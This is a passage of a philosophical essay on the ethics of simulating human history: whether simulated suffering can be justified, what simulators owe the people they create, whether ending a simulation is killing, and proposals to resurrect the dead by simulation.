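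This defence fails for the 10 billion people whose lives are not worth living, because existing was no benefit to them. It also works badly for the plague's victims. The weaver was already forty when the infection reached Florence. If the simulators had deleted the bacterium that morning, he would have been the same man with more years to live. He would have been someone else only on Leibniz's extreme view, and few people believe that missing one illness would have made them a different person. The plague may benefit people conceived after it, but the weaver suffers from it and gets nothing in return.

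Unlike parents, simulators could save the starting state of a simulated baby's brain and run it again with clean water and enough food. It is debatable whether this would be the same person living a better life, but nobody could say that her existence had depended on dirty water. So the more control simulators have over how their people come to exist, the less they can use the non-identity problem as a defense.

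A choice might be wrong even if no individual has a complaint. Parfit's depletion case has led many philosophers to reject the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. On an impersonal view such as the total view, running history is worse than running a paradise because the people in the paradise would have better lives, even though they would be different people. This fully restores Pearce's objection.

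The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A simulator who accepted this could defend running a vast number of drab, hungry histories instead of a single paradise, as long as each history had a positive total. However, she would need far more computing power than the paradise would, and she would have to explain why she did not use it to run more paradises.

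Other philosophers hold that an act can harm someone without making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On this view, a simulator who gives a woman three days of agony harms her, even if her life is good and she would not otherwise have existed. Others judge the act by the agent's motives, so they would consider it wrong to create people as museum exhibits, whatever their lives were like. A few accept that nobody does wrong in such cases. That seems right for parents who could have had a healthier child with somebody else, but is much harder to accept for a simulator who could have left out the plague.

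#### Miserable lives and happy ones

Many people think that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no comparable reason to create someone just because her life would be happy. This view is called the asymmetry. Jan Narveson expressed the second half by writing that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". If the happiness of a life is no reason to create it, the +90 billion in the illustration does not count. That leaves only the −50 billion from the miserable lives, so the simulation should not go ahead. Dainton's suggestion that refusing might be immoral would fail even if every life were good.

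The neutral half of the asymmetry is hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding a woman to the world leaves it exactly as good as before, whether her life scores +1 or +3. Then the two additions must be equally good, although she is better off at +3. The philosopher John Broome rejects this kind of neutrality. A defender can answer that the worlds with and without her cannot be ranked, rather than being exactly equal in value. This avoids the contradiction but makes many choices impossible to settle.

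The asymmetry also has consequences outside simulations. Any large human population will include some miserable people, so if happy lives could never offset miserable ones, it would have been better for humanity to stop having children long ago. Those who find that unbelievable can adopt a weaker version, in which happy lives can offset miserable ones but no one is ever obliged to create them. A simulator would then be permitted to run a history whose total welfare is positive, at least if she had no better option, but would do nothing wrong by not running it.

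Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. On the strict version, only suffering counts. Running an ancestor simulation is then worse than not running it, even if every life in it is worth living, because those lives still include pain and grief. Only preventing more suffering elsewhere could justify it. Critics reply that on this view it would be good to end all life painlessly, and wrong to create a paradise in which someone felt a single minor pain.

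A milder version of negative utilitarianism gives suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. In the illustration with the worst lives at −5, the total turns negative once the badness of a miserable life counts for more than 1.8 times as much as the same amount of goodness in a happy one. Many people who don't consider themselves negative utilitarians might accept a factor of two.

#### Ivan Karamazov's refusal

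Some people refuse to weigh the suffering against any good that might come of it. In the chapter *Rebellion* of Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about a girl of five whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing outhouse all night. He also describes a boy of eight who lamed a general's favourite dog with a stone. The general had his hounds tear the boy to pieces in front of his mother. Ivan talks only about children because nobody can say they deserved to suffer. He accepts that a day may come when everyone understands what all the suffering was for, and that he might then join in praising God. He refuses in advance, because he thinks such a harmony is not worth the tears of one tortured child.

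Then he asks Alyosha whether, as the architect of human destiny, he would agree to torture one small child to death if that were the only way to make everyone happy in the end. Alyosha says he would not. For someone who shares that answer, changing +90 billion to +90 trillion makes no difference. A faithful rerun of history would also include many such children.

Ivan also argues that the boy's mother may forgive the general for her own grief, but has no right to forgive him for what her son went through. The same reasoning applies to Dainton's defence. 90 billion people who are glad to exist can speak only for themselves, so their gladness cannot settle what a simulator may do to the girl in the outhouse.

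The obvious reply to Ivan is that parents have always had children in a world where some children will be tortured. If nothing can justify taking part in that, the human race should have died out, and even Ivan admits that "one can hardly live in rebellion". But parents do not know that their own child will be a victim, usually have good reason to think otherwise, and cannot have a child in any other world. A simulator rerunning a known history may know exactly which child will be in the outhouse, and she could unlock the door. Ivan makes the torture essential to everyone else's happiness, but for most purposes a simulator could do without it. We can conclude that she should unlock the door without believing that a child's torment outweighs any amount of happiness.

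Alyosha replies that Christ can forgive everything because he gave his innocent blood for all, which a simulator who has suffered nothing cannot claim. She might promise the child a happy afterlife, but Ivan doubts that anything later could atone for the tears.

### A thousand runs of the same history

A civilization that can run human history once can easily run it a thousand times, and Pearce fears that it would re-enact every atrocity. How much worse many runs would be than one depends on whether an experience that happens twice in exactly the same way counts twice.

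In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. According to the thesis he calls Duplication, there are two distinct experiences that feel the same. According to Unification, both brains produce a single experience. An advanced civilization could create such a pair by running one program, containing a simulated mind and its whole virtual world, on two identical computers, which would then go through the same steps.

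Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that if Unification were true, making a copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing a man would do no harm if his exact brain state already existed somewhere else. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

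His other main argument concerns evidence. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers will, by chance, misread it as 3.1. We can trust our own reading because far more observers see the right figure than the wrong one. Unification would count each possible experience once, however many people had it, so the correct readings would not outnumber the mistakes.

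When Bostrom wrote, he had found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, and a surgeon who swaps them piece by piece until each lies where the other was. You never jump across the table at any step, yet you end up on the far side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that whatever this shows about personal identity, two experiences occur throughout.

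In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines several 21-year-olds with a terminal illness whose brains we could scan and emulate, so that they lived on inside a computer. We could emulate many different people once each, or emulate one of them, Alice, the same number of times. Kent sees no reason to care whether Alice's lives run at the same time or one after another. But he finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. "Replication inferiority" is the view that repeated lives are worth less than new ones, and "replication futility" is the view that they add no value. Someone can accept replication futility without accepting Unification, by believing that each Alice has experiences of her own but that repeating them adds no value.

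These views give very different totals for 1,000 identical runs of the illustrative history. Replication inferiority has no agreed formula, so the table uses a stand-in that halves the weight of each repeat. All totals are in billions.

| How the repeats count | Worst lives at −5 | Worst lives at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every run counts in full | +40,000 | −10,000 |
| Each run counts half as much as the one before | +80 | −20 |
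| Only the first run counts | +40 | −10 |
| Good lives count by halves, bad lives in full | −49,820 | −99,820 |

The last row matters because Kent assumes throughout that Alice's life is good, and his reasons don't carry over easily to bad lives. He says he would feel at best muted gratitude for a promise to replay an extra year of his life, but someone facing a year of torture might care a great deal about whether it would be replayed. He also thinks it may be unfair to give Alice many lives while others get none, but nobody thinks fairness requires spreading agony across more people. If joys count for less when repeated but pains still count in full, the illustrative history with its worst lives at −5 goes from good to bad on the fourth run.

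The answer also depends on what makes a life go well. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that identical copies have the same interests, because a person's commitments define her interests. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a thousand identical mothers who want their child to live share one wish, and a thousand deaths frustrate that one wish. But the paper allows that if welfare depends on experience, each copy may have to count separately. Pain is an experience, so the second view seems the better guide to suffering in a simulation.

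If Bostrom is right about how to count experiences, a simulator's choice of wiring might change how much suffering her plague contains. He imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and sliding insulation between the halves, until there are two computers running the same mind. He thinks the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because either half could then run differently if its inputs changed. He argues that leaky insulation or unreliable parts could even produce a fractional number of experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this "slicing problem" among the challenges to digital consciousness, since some people find it absurd that insulation could double a mind. Kent suggests that the difficulty of counting lends some support to the idea that separate copies share a single set of experiences.

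A simulator might try to excuse an exact rerun of the real past by arguing that only the first occurrence of an experience counts, so the replay adds no suffering. But by the same argument it adds no happiness, so she could not also claim, as Dainton does, that she was giving billions of people the benefit of existing.

In any case, she could not replay history exactly. Nobody recorded the state of a single fourteenth-century brain, so she would have to invent most of what her people thought and felt, and their experiences would differ from the originals'. She could easily repeat her own simulation exactly by using the same program, starting state and random numbers, but a historian learns nothing new from watching the same run twice. Exact repeats would mostly happen when somebody wanted to watch a simulation again, or when a director went back a few seconds to correct a mistake.

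A researcher would change something each time, for instance by letting a different ship carry the infection. If her runs all began with the same century, she could simulate that century once and copy the result, so that nobody lived through it a thousand times. After that the histories would diverge. Kent argues that copies with tiny differences, such as a slightly altered shade of red, should count almost exactly as identical copies do, but the differences between these histories would grow. A wedding would happen a month late and a different child would be born, because who is born depends on when conception happens, which is also what creates the non-identity problem. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways. Within a few generations, each run would contain only people who had never lived in any other. Replication inferiority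 and futility would not discount their lives unless one thought that different people's lives can be similar enough to count as near-copies, and Kent strongly warns against applying that view to present-day human beings. The total for 1,000 such runs is therefore about 1,000 times the total for one, whether that total is positive or negative.

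## What simulators would owe the people they create

A simulation can contain far more happiness than misery and still wrong the people in it. Parents who lie to their son for forty years wrong him even if he enjoys his life. Simulators face similar complaints, which would remain even if everyone agreed on how to add up happiness and misery across lives.

### A second-rate existence

Dainton thinks the complaint that simulated lives are second-rate applies at most to passive simulations. He bases this on Nozick's experience machine, which few people would plug into permanently.

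Nozick's experience machine could make you feel that you were writing a great novel while you floated in a tank without knowing it. Dainton quotes Nozick as saying that what disturbs us most about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". You would not have written a novel, because the program chose every sentence, and the friends who praised it would not exist. These are faults of a passive, solitary life. In a simulation where people act from their own minds and share a world, a woman who writes a poem chooses the words herself, and the neighbour who cries over it is a real person. Nozick's example gives no reason to think her life worse than any other poet's.

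Dainton's other argument, that a missing material world hardly matters if nobody can detect its absence, is weaker. In a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *David Chalmers on Reality+*, Chalmers discusses someone who badly wants a monogamous relationship and dies happy without learning that her partner was unfaithful. He expects most people to agree that her life went worse than it would have with a faithful partner, although it felt the same. So a loss can matter even if nobody notices it, as long as the person cared about what she lost.

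By that standard, most simulated people would lose little. A weaver wants his wife to love him and his children to outlive him, and he has probably never wondered what his loom is ultimately made of. An astronomer who has spent her life studying the stars loses more if the simulators have stored them only as points of light. People surrounded by shadow people lose the most. Simulators who fill a village with shadow people spare the villagers who would have suffered, but a conscious mother there may then love a child who has no consciousness. The more suffering the simulators remove this way, the more the remaining conscious lives resemble life in the experience machine.

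### Deception and consent

Dainton takes deception more seriously. The people in an ancestor simulation believe they live in an ordinary physical world, and the simulators create and maintain that belief. In doing so, they deceive billions of people over what feels like thousands of years inside the simulation.

A simulation need not deceive its inhabitants about everything. Dainton points out that people who share a simulated world can explore it, disagree about it and discover their mistakes. A baker who says he has run out of flour is right about the only kind of flour he has ever handled. His false beliefs concern what underlies his world and who is responsible for it. A simulator who started such a world and then left it alone might say that she deceives him no more than nature deceived people who thought the sun went round the earth. She could not say this if she gave him memories of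 a childhood he never had, or if she edited the memory of anyone who noticed an error, as Bostrom suggests simulators could. A scholar who worked out the truth about her world and then had that memory erased would clearly have been deceived.

The objection has little force against a short trip that someone chooses for himself. Dainton imagines a man worn down by his job in the twenty-second century who spends a couple of days in England during the Napoleonic Wars, convinced that he belongs there. He chose the delusion, and it is brief and harmless. But Dainton acknowledges in a footnote that on some theories of personal identity, nobody survives a sudden replacement of his memories and character. If one of those theories is right, the man has consented on behalf of someone else, who will exist for only two days and never agreed to the trip. Dainton's own theory, which bases identity on consciousness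 alone, avoids this result. A trip to a plague year would raise a further problem, because a traveller who wanted to leave would not remember that he could. A responsible operator would have to watch for distress and wake him.

Simulated people have no earlier life in which to choose anything. Dainton finds it conceivable that future simulators will consider the deception wrong but outweighed by "the boon of existence". That would be a poor excuse, because the weaver's existence does not depend on the lie. The simulators could tell him the truth on any day of his life, and he would still have had all the days before it. The research does depend on the lie, since he behaves like a medieval weaver only as long as he thinks he is one. So the simulators have to weigh the deception against what they learn from him. A simulator who only wanted to give people good lives would not need to deceive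 them.

Gualeni (2020), in *Artificial Beings Worthy of Moral Consideration in Virtual Environments*, accepts only an arrangement in which the artificial beings know what a virtual world contains and what will happen there, and are free to decide whether to enter it and when to leave. The usual ancestor simulation cannot meet these terms, because nobody can ask its inhabitants beforehand, and people who knew that they could leave a famine would not act as their ancestors did. Simulators could come closer by first creating minds outside the simulation, explaining the project, and asking for volunteers to forget it all and live through the fourteenth century. The volunteers would be in the position of Dainton's holidaymaker, but would risk decades rather than a weekend.

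Simulators might design minds that are certain to consent. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a new mind's preferences for this purpose. They compare it with altering sperm and eggs so that children will have particular dispositions, which they expect to be more controversial than teaching children the same values. Gualeni objects more strongly, comparing programming a mind to be content with its confinement to a lobotomy rather than a vaccination, because it limits what the mind could ever want or experience instead of protecting its long-term interests. It would also spoil an ancestor simulation, because a historian could learn very little about those who lived through the plague from people who did not mind it.

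### Parents and gods

Nobody consents to being born, and few people think that parents wrong a child just by having one, so a lack of consent is not enough to condemn simulators. Gualeni thinks they still bear more responsibility than parents, because they design both the inhabitants and the world, while parents have at most some influence over the child. A mother in 1315 could not stop the rain that was rotting the wheat, but a simulator decides whether it rains. Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, which people do, from natural evil, such as floods. Gualeni would hold the makers of a virtual world responsible for every natural evil in it.

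Gualeni also argues that it is wrong to put such beings into any virtual world built for human purposes. All such worlds, he says, will cause their inhabitants significant damage and frustration, and developers could prevent this by leaving the inhabitants out. His first premise seems to generalize too far from games and training programs, in which characters exist to be shot at or beaten at tennis. His second would also count against having children, since parents could prevent every harm to a child by not having her. But simulators, unlike most parents, could give the same child a much better world, so Gualeni's comparison is a stronger objection to leaving a painful history unaltered than to creating people at all.

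In his later article on artificial universes, Gualeni argues that creators' responsibilities depend on how far they can predict, correct or stop events. On this view, a simulator who can only start the simulation has much the same responsibilities as a parent, while Bostrom's simulators have greater ones because they can edit individual memories.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that anyone who gives one being less moral consideration than another must name a relevant difference between them. They argue that only psychological and social properties can be relevant, so whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon does not matter in itself. Having created someone is a relevant social relationship, and they think it increases what the creator owes that person.

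Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After two years its owner decides that he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who give their son eight happy years and then kill him painlessly on his ninth birthday so that they can buy a boat. The parents would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen, but hardly anyone would accept that excuse. The boy does in a sense owe his existence to his parents, but that doesn't entitle them to kill him.

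Schwitzgebel and Garza think that someone with deep control over a mind and its surroundings may be more like its god than its parent. University of Essex's *We might one day create virtual worlds* (2022) also describes the makers of such worlds as literal gods, who control the physics and can do anything they like to the inhabitants. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that if the inhabitants have a word for "god", it might refer to the person running the machine. They conclude that this person would have a god's obligations, probably including a duty to ensure that the inhabitants do not suffer needlessly.

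Parents may let a surgeon hurt their daughter for her own sake, but nobody thinks they may starve her to research a book about hunger. If simulators owe the people they create anything like what parents owe their children, suffering in a simulation is not justified merely because a historian needs it for her research. It must benefit the people who undergo it or prevent something terrible.

### Whom these duties cover

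The duties apply only to beings that matter morally for their own sake. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that consciousness is what makes a being matter. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it towards five philosophical zombies, beings that closely resemble us but experience nothing. Most people he has polled would sacrifice the zombies. But Chalmers thinks that a full simulation of a human brain is conscious, and concludes that it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He asks anyone who disagrees to suppose that we are simulated, and to consider whether our simulators may kill five of us to save one of themselves.

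Chalmers thinks a being can matter morally even if it cannot enjoy or suffer anything. He argues that it would be monstrous to kill someone who had a rich conscious life but no pleasure or pain just to save an hour on the way to work. On this view, simulators might prevent all suffering by creating people who cannot feel good or bad, but they would still not be free to delete those people.

Others would extend the duties to some minds that may feel nothing. Gualeni adapts a criterion from the philosopher Erica Neely (2014), who bases moral standing on interests, such as running one's own life and continuing to exist unharmed. In her view, suffering is only how biological creatures express such interests. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can make its life go better or worse.

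If Neely or Mogensen is right, some shadow people might have claims on their simulator, depending on how she builds them. If the machine pieces a baker together from stored patterns whenever a customer looks at him, he has no aims of his own. A baker who plans his week and works to keep the shop open might have some, even if he feels nothing. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers qualifies his earlier claim that only conscious beings matter, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he allows that planning or reasoning might carry some moral weight without consciousness. He would still kill the unconscious being if he had to choose. So replacing famine victims with shadow people would be a great improvement, but the simulator might still have duties towards the shadow people.

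### A simulated famine

Suppose a historian is simulating northern Europe and has reached 1315. It has rained since spring, and the harvest has failed. She wants to find out why some villages will lose a tenth of their people and others a third. On her screen, a woman is boiling bark for her children.

The historian can pause the simulation before she makes a decision. A parent with a hungry child has to act today, but the historian could spend a year thinking and asking for advice while no time passes for the people in the simulation. She can therefore never excuse a bad decision as an emergency.

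A simulator studying the famine of 1315 could intervene by giving the villagers a dry August or sending a ship full of grain. Because she chose the weather, this would be less like charity than like ending a harm she was causing. Intervening would make a study of cathedral building somewhat less accurate, but it might ruin her study of hunger. She could try to reduce how much the hunger hurts while leaving the fields bare. But the pain is part of what makes people eat their seed corn or abandon their homes, so the villagers would no longer behave as the real ones did. She could also end the famine as soon as she had her answer, as doctors sometimes stop a trial early.

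A duty to intervene would not end with the famine. Women would still die in childbirth, and the lord would still lock people in his dungeon. A historian who believed she had to stop the rain that caused the famine would need a reason not to prevent these harms too, and if she prevented them all, she would no longer be simulating the Middle Ages. Respect for people's freedom might be a reason not to intervene in some cases, but not in the case of rain. Nor would it be a reason to leave the lord alone, since Gualeni, following John Stuart Mill, accepts that one may restrain people who would harm others. A duty to intervene would therefore rule out most faithful simulations of the past.

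The historian could also tell the villagers the truth. That would end the deception and let them say what they wanted for the first time, but it would also end the simulation's usefulness as history. The news might surprise them less than it would us, because they already believe that someone made their world and controls its weather, and they have been begging him to stop the rain. After answering them, the historian could hardly justify letting it continue. The truth alone would not feed anyone, so it makes sense to reveal it only along with help, or afterwards, when the survivors could choose between staying and moving to a gentler world. Some might find the truth painful. Chalmers says in the Future of Life Institute interview that his career would seem hollow if he learned that a script had guaranteed its success. The historian could at least assure the villagers that their choices had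 been their own.

If the historian lets the famine run, her main justification is what she will learn. Chalmers's view makes this hard to defend. If simulated people count as much as anyone else, what she learns from a famine that kills a million of them would have to prevent a disaster of at least that size, and her special duties as their creator would require an even greater benefit. He also imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans to study their reactions, and says that this would be horrific if they were conscious. The historian is doing something similar, although the rain makes it look less like her own act. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, writes that the badness of a simulated world would seem to reflect its makers' intentional cruelty or "callous disregard", and the historian's case would be one of disregard.

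The historian might argue that she is sparing real people, since nobody could ethically starve a province to see what happens. Saad suggests simulations as a substitute for experiments that would harm people or animals, but the simulated subjects he describes are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. If the historian's subjects were conscious and suffered, she would be carrying out the same unethical experiment in a simulation.

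Finally, the historian could switch the machine off. That would end the hunger immediately, but it would also end the lives of everyone who would have survived it, which is two people in three even in her worst villages. She cannot call this mercy, as a doctor sometimes may when an easy death is all he can offer a patient, because she can send grain instead.

### Whether switching it off is killing

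Whether stopping a simulation harms the people in it depends on what happens to their saved states. If a historian stores the exact state of a simulated village and resumes it a century later, the villagers continue where they left off and notice nothing. If she deletes it, or keeps it and never runs it again, none of them will ever have another experience. This is bad because of what they lose, even though nobody is frightened or in pain when it happens. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if dying young is a great deprivation for someone who could have lived long, so is being erased early by an owner for a digital mind.

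In *Reality+*, Chalmers asks when it is permissible to create a simulation and when it is permissible to end one. He sees few ethical problems in simulating a universe without life, and notes that cosmologists already simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board. The problems arise when a simulation includes minds. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that we should not kill conscious simulated beings for convenience, or indiscriminately create them and turn them off. If he is right that they matter as much as we do, ending a populated world to free up a computer is mass killing. Gualeni suggests that an advanced civilization might regard it as comparable to genocide.

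A simulator can't excuse shutting down a simulation by saying that she isn't killing anyone, only ceasing to pay for the electricity. Even if people have no general duty to keep strangers alive at their own expense, she made the simulated people and made them dependent on her machine. Parents who stop feeding their baby can't claim that they merely stopped helping, for the same reason.

A simulator could also argue that shutting down a simulation takes nothing from the people in it, because their lives exist anyway as a mathematical structure. The simulation would only trace out those lives, much as a computer prints the digits of pi without creating them. This argument proves too much, because it also implies that starting the simulation gave nobody a life and that flooding simulated fields made nobody hungry.

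Copying makes it harder to say what a simulator owes the people in a simulation. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five near-identical ones, each with all its memories, and think that the death of one of them ten minutes later would be less tragic than the death of someone unique. By that reasoning, a simulator who copies a whole simulation and deletes the copy moments later does little harm. Once the two have run separately for a few years, each contains children and memories that the other lacks, and deleting either would be far worse.

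Rewinding a simulation can still end lives, though it seems gentler than deletion. Gualeni suggests that creators with complete control could go back and edit events until nobody had suffered oppression at any point in their own timeline. Suppose the historian watches the famine until 1317, then returns to the saved state of 1314 and sends good weather. Everyone alive in 1314 gets a better future, but any child conceived after that point is gone, so for those children rewinding was the same as termination. The hunger also still happened, just as a patient who wakes in agony during an operation has still suffered even if a drug later erases the memory.

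The historian may instead have planned from the start to end the simulation in 1350, and she could argue that nobody alive in that year would have existed without her plan. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss the same argument about a steer that lives happily on a hillside and exists only because a rancher plans to slaughter it. They are unsure whether the argument justifies eating the steer, but they reject it for beings with minds like ours.

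The computation needed to keep a simulation running is also a weak excuse for ending it. If 400 million people are alive on the last day, giving each of them another fifty years would take only 0.4% of the computation needed for all the lives in human history, on Bostrom's figures. His planet-sized computer could do it in less than a ten-millionth of a second. The harder problem is that those people will have children, who will also have a claim to go on living. Human parents can expect their responsibilities to shrink as a child learns to manage alone, but simulated people will always depend on the machine. The historian could move them all to a kinder world when her research ends, but somebody would have to keep that world running.

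## Bringing back particular dead people

Simulators could re-create the past to recover the minds of the people who died in it, planning from the start to move everyone to a kinder world and give them the long, happy lives they never had. This is the strongest benevolent reason for re-creating a painful history, because the people who suffer would also be the ones who benefit, as with surgery, and because a paradise full of new people would not bring back the dead.

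### The proposed method

In *You Only Live Twice* (2019), Alexey Turchin imagines a superintelligent AI bringing back most people who ever lived. It would first collect all the evidence it could about the past, including letters, photographs, internet archives, brain scans, and DNA from graves, old furniture and soil. It would then simulate human history from known starting conditions and steer it towards known results, so that Homer, for example, writes the *Iliad*. When a simulated person died, the AI would save the state of their mind. After the simulated history ended, it would restart the saved minds in a second simulation. This would look at first like the afterlife each person had expected, and they would gradually learn where they really were.

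Jacob Cannell's forum post *Resurrection through simulation* (2012) describes much the same method. The simulation must match all the surviving evidence, and it fills in likely details where there is none.

Turchin argues against bringing people back one at a time, though it might seem kinder. He says that simulating one man's life means simulating parts of the hundreds or thousands of lives that touched his, and that this work is mostly wasted if only he comes back. Each piece of evidence is also more useful when the AI simulates everyone. If a town had a tower, for example, the AI can infer that everybody who lived there knew about it.

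The physicist Frank Tipler had an earlier plan that needs no records. As Dainton summarizes it, there are only finitely many possible human streams of consciousness of limited length, so a computer in the far future with practically unlimited power could run them all, including those of everyone who has died. Dainton thinks the plan rests on "a good many colossal ifs". In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler puts the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁵ bits, which allows 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ different contents. Most of these would be gibberish, but those that amounted to a human memory would still vastly outnumber the 100 billion people who have lived. The plan would also be a terrible way to rescue anyone, because it would run every possible life of torment, almost none of which anyone had ever had to endure.

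### Whether anyone has to live through the pain again

Tipler did not think simulators would have to repeat the past. They could give a healthy body the memories that a person had at death, or twenty minutes or ten years earlier, and continue from there. Turchin concedes that if an AI could work out someone's state of mind without simulating the life that led to it, nobody would need to simulate history. But for most of the dead, no record of those memories exists. Simulating a life is a way to infer them from things the AI might know, such as the person's DNA and childhood circumstances.

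Simulators would have to create some memories artificially anyway. Turchin suggests that the data might go back only to the early twentieth century, when good records become common. If the simulation also began then, a woman who was sixty at the start would need sixty years of memories she had not lived through in the simulation. If simulators could create those convincingly, they could hardly claim that a man who died in 1950 had to live through two world wars to remember them. They could only say that living through the wars would make his memories more accurate.

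Turchin accepts this trade-off between accuracy and suffering. He says an exact copy of you would have to go through all the suffering of your life again. He would skip only unbearable pain, such as burning to death, and approximate its effects on the mind. Most people never feel such pain, so skipping it would leave most of the copies accurate, but it would also leave most of history's suffering in place, including nearly all the hunger and grief.

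He also suggests skipping some lesser pains. Suppose a man has toothache all night and then has to decide whether to pay for an implant. The AI could leave out the night and choose the man's decision at random. It could probably go much further, because it only needs to recover what was left in a person's mind at the end of their life. A woman of seventy may remember that she had toothache at twenty, but very little of how each hour felt.

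Simulators could leave out many deaths too. They could save the mind of a weaver in Florence on the morning before his first swelling appeared, and let a shadow person die in front of his family. He would not remember his last few days, and would probably be glad of that. But his family would still grieve, and a simulator who also removed their grief would soon be giving them different lives.

The search for the right history could itself cause enormous suffering. If a king who should have reigned for forty years dies in childhood, the simulation is of little use for recovering his subjects. If the simulators start again, the people in the failed run will still have suffered, and deleting them would be killing. If the simulators rescued them as well, a thousand failed attempts at the whole of history would add 100 trillion people who had never lived before. Steering events would avoid these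 failed runs, but heavy steering means scripting people's choices, which would then no longer come from the minds the simulators want to recover.

### Whether it would be the same person

Turchin admits that uncertainty about the past grows exponentially with distance. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's post knew roughly a page of facts about a grandfather, and wanted only someone who could pass a "grandfather turing test". A page holds perhaps 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and Tipler's figure for a brain is about forty billion times larger. Much of what a brain contains is the same in everyone, such as the wiring that lets us see edges, and DNA would help reconstruct some of the rest. But the simulators couldn't learn from either whom the grandfather had loved before he married, so they would have to make it up, and the simulated man would remember it as true.

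Most of the dead left less than a page of records. Where almost no traces remain, Turchin would use shadow people or fill in the details at random, which would produce people typical of their time and place. But a typical peasant of 1348 would not be any of the peasants who died that year. So the wish to rescue the dead gives simulators little reason to re-create the fourteenth century, or any other period whose people left hardly any records.

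Babies are an exception. A girl who died of a fever at three weeks had hardly any memories to recover. If anything could bring her back, it would be her DNA and a good home, so the simulators would have no reason to give her the fever again.

Turchin's remedy for lost information depends on other universes. In his example, Bob remembers a dead friend called John S., but not whether the S stood for Smith or Simpson. Bob lets a quantum coin decide, and it comes up Simpson. If his friend was Smith, he has brought back the wrong man. But if every possible universe exists, another Bob with the same memories has lost a John Simpson, and his coin may come up Smith. By tossing the coin and treating the resulting person well, each Bob helps to bring back the other's friend. Turchin would settle the unknown details of simulated lives in the same way, so that everyone who died would return somewhere.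 This assumes a great deal about physics. It also means that our simulators would put strangers through the plague as their part of an exchange with simulators in other universes, which they could never check.

Even a perfect copy might not be the person who died. Turchin holds that if there are no souls, a copy who cannot tell from the inside whether she is the original is the same person. The philosopher Antony Flew objected to Tipler that a replica of someone is only a replica. According to Tipler, Flew later qualified this by citing an English court's ruling that a flying boat was a "ship" under a law from the time of Elizabeth I. Flew said that if we ever met exact copies of people, it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" in the same way. He added that it would also be reasonable for someone alive today to care about her future copy as she cares about herself tomorrow.

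It is easier to doubt that a copy is the same person when the original is still alive. A woman about to burn at the stake would seem to have every reason to fear the fire, even if an exact copy of her had just woken up in paradise. If that copy is not her, it is hard to see why one made after her death would be. Turchin could answer that she has two futures, one of them very good. Philosophers have not settled whether such a copy would be the same person.

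The simulators saved the simulated woman's mind and restarted it in the afterlife, so the woman who wakes there is at least as closely connected to the one who suffered as anyone is to the person she was the day before. But she may not be the woman who died centuries ago. If she isn't, she is a new person, and the simulators made her suffer so that she would resemble somebody else.

In a 1996 mailing-list thread, *The prospect of immor(t)ality*, one reader complained that Tipler's resurrected people would be "chimeras", since nobody could know which of many possible lives had happened. Someone replied by asking what the chimeras would think of their lives if they woke up in a paradise they liked. They might well be delighted, but if they had never lived before, the simulators could have created other delighted people without making anyone live through a famine.

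### Whether the afterlife makes up for it

Cannell suggests that the joy of an afterlife could far outweigh the suffering before it, which is finite and relatively small. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since a weaver's forty hard years in Florence are few compared with ten thousand wonderful ones. But Pearce's objection still applies, because the simulators could give ten thousand wonderful years to somebody new without making them live through the hard ones first.

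Cannell recognises this, and describes a choice between generic people who never suffer, whom we value somewhat less, and specific historical people who suffer at first, whom we value more. The value of having these people rather than others must then justify all the re-created pain. He thinks humans typically value themselves most, then their family, then people they have known, and so on. He concludes that the balance heavily favours re-creating lost loved ones, and that many other people from history might come "along for the ride". A man may reasonably want his grandmother back, but that is a poor reason to put millions of strangers through her century as well.

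The dead may have a claim to be brought back. One critic in the discussion of Cannell's post replies that the simulators are choosing between two minds that don't yet exist, one modelled on somebody who once lived and the other on a better design. Another participant answers that the dead person does exist, in the past, and that we already respect the wishes of the dead and think it wrong to ruin their reputations.

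Turchin points out that we look after terminally ill people, although creating new, healthy children would be far cheaper. Pearce uses nearly the same comparison to argue the opposite, since we care for sick children but do not set out to create more of them. They disagree about whether a dead woman is more like a patient waiting for treatment or a child not yet conceived. Turchin's comparison fits better if the simulated woman would really be the same person, and Pearce's fits better if she would only be a lookalike.

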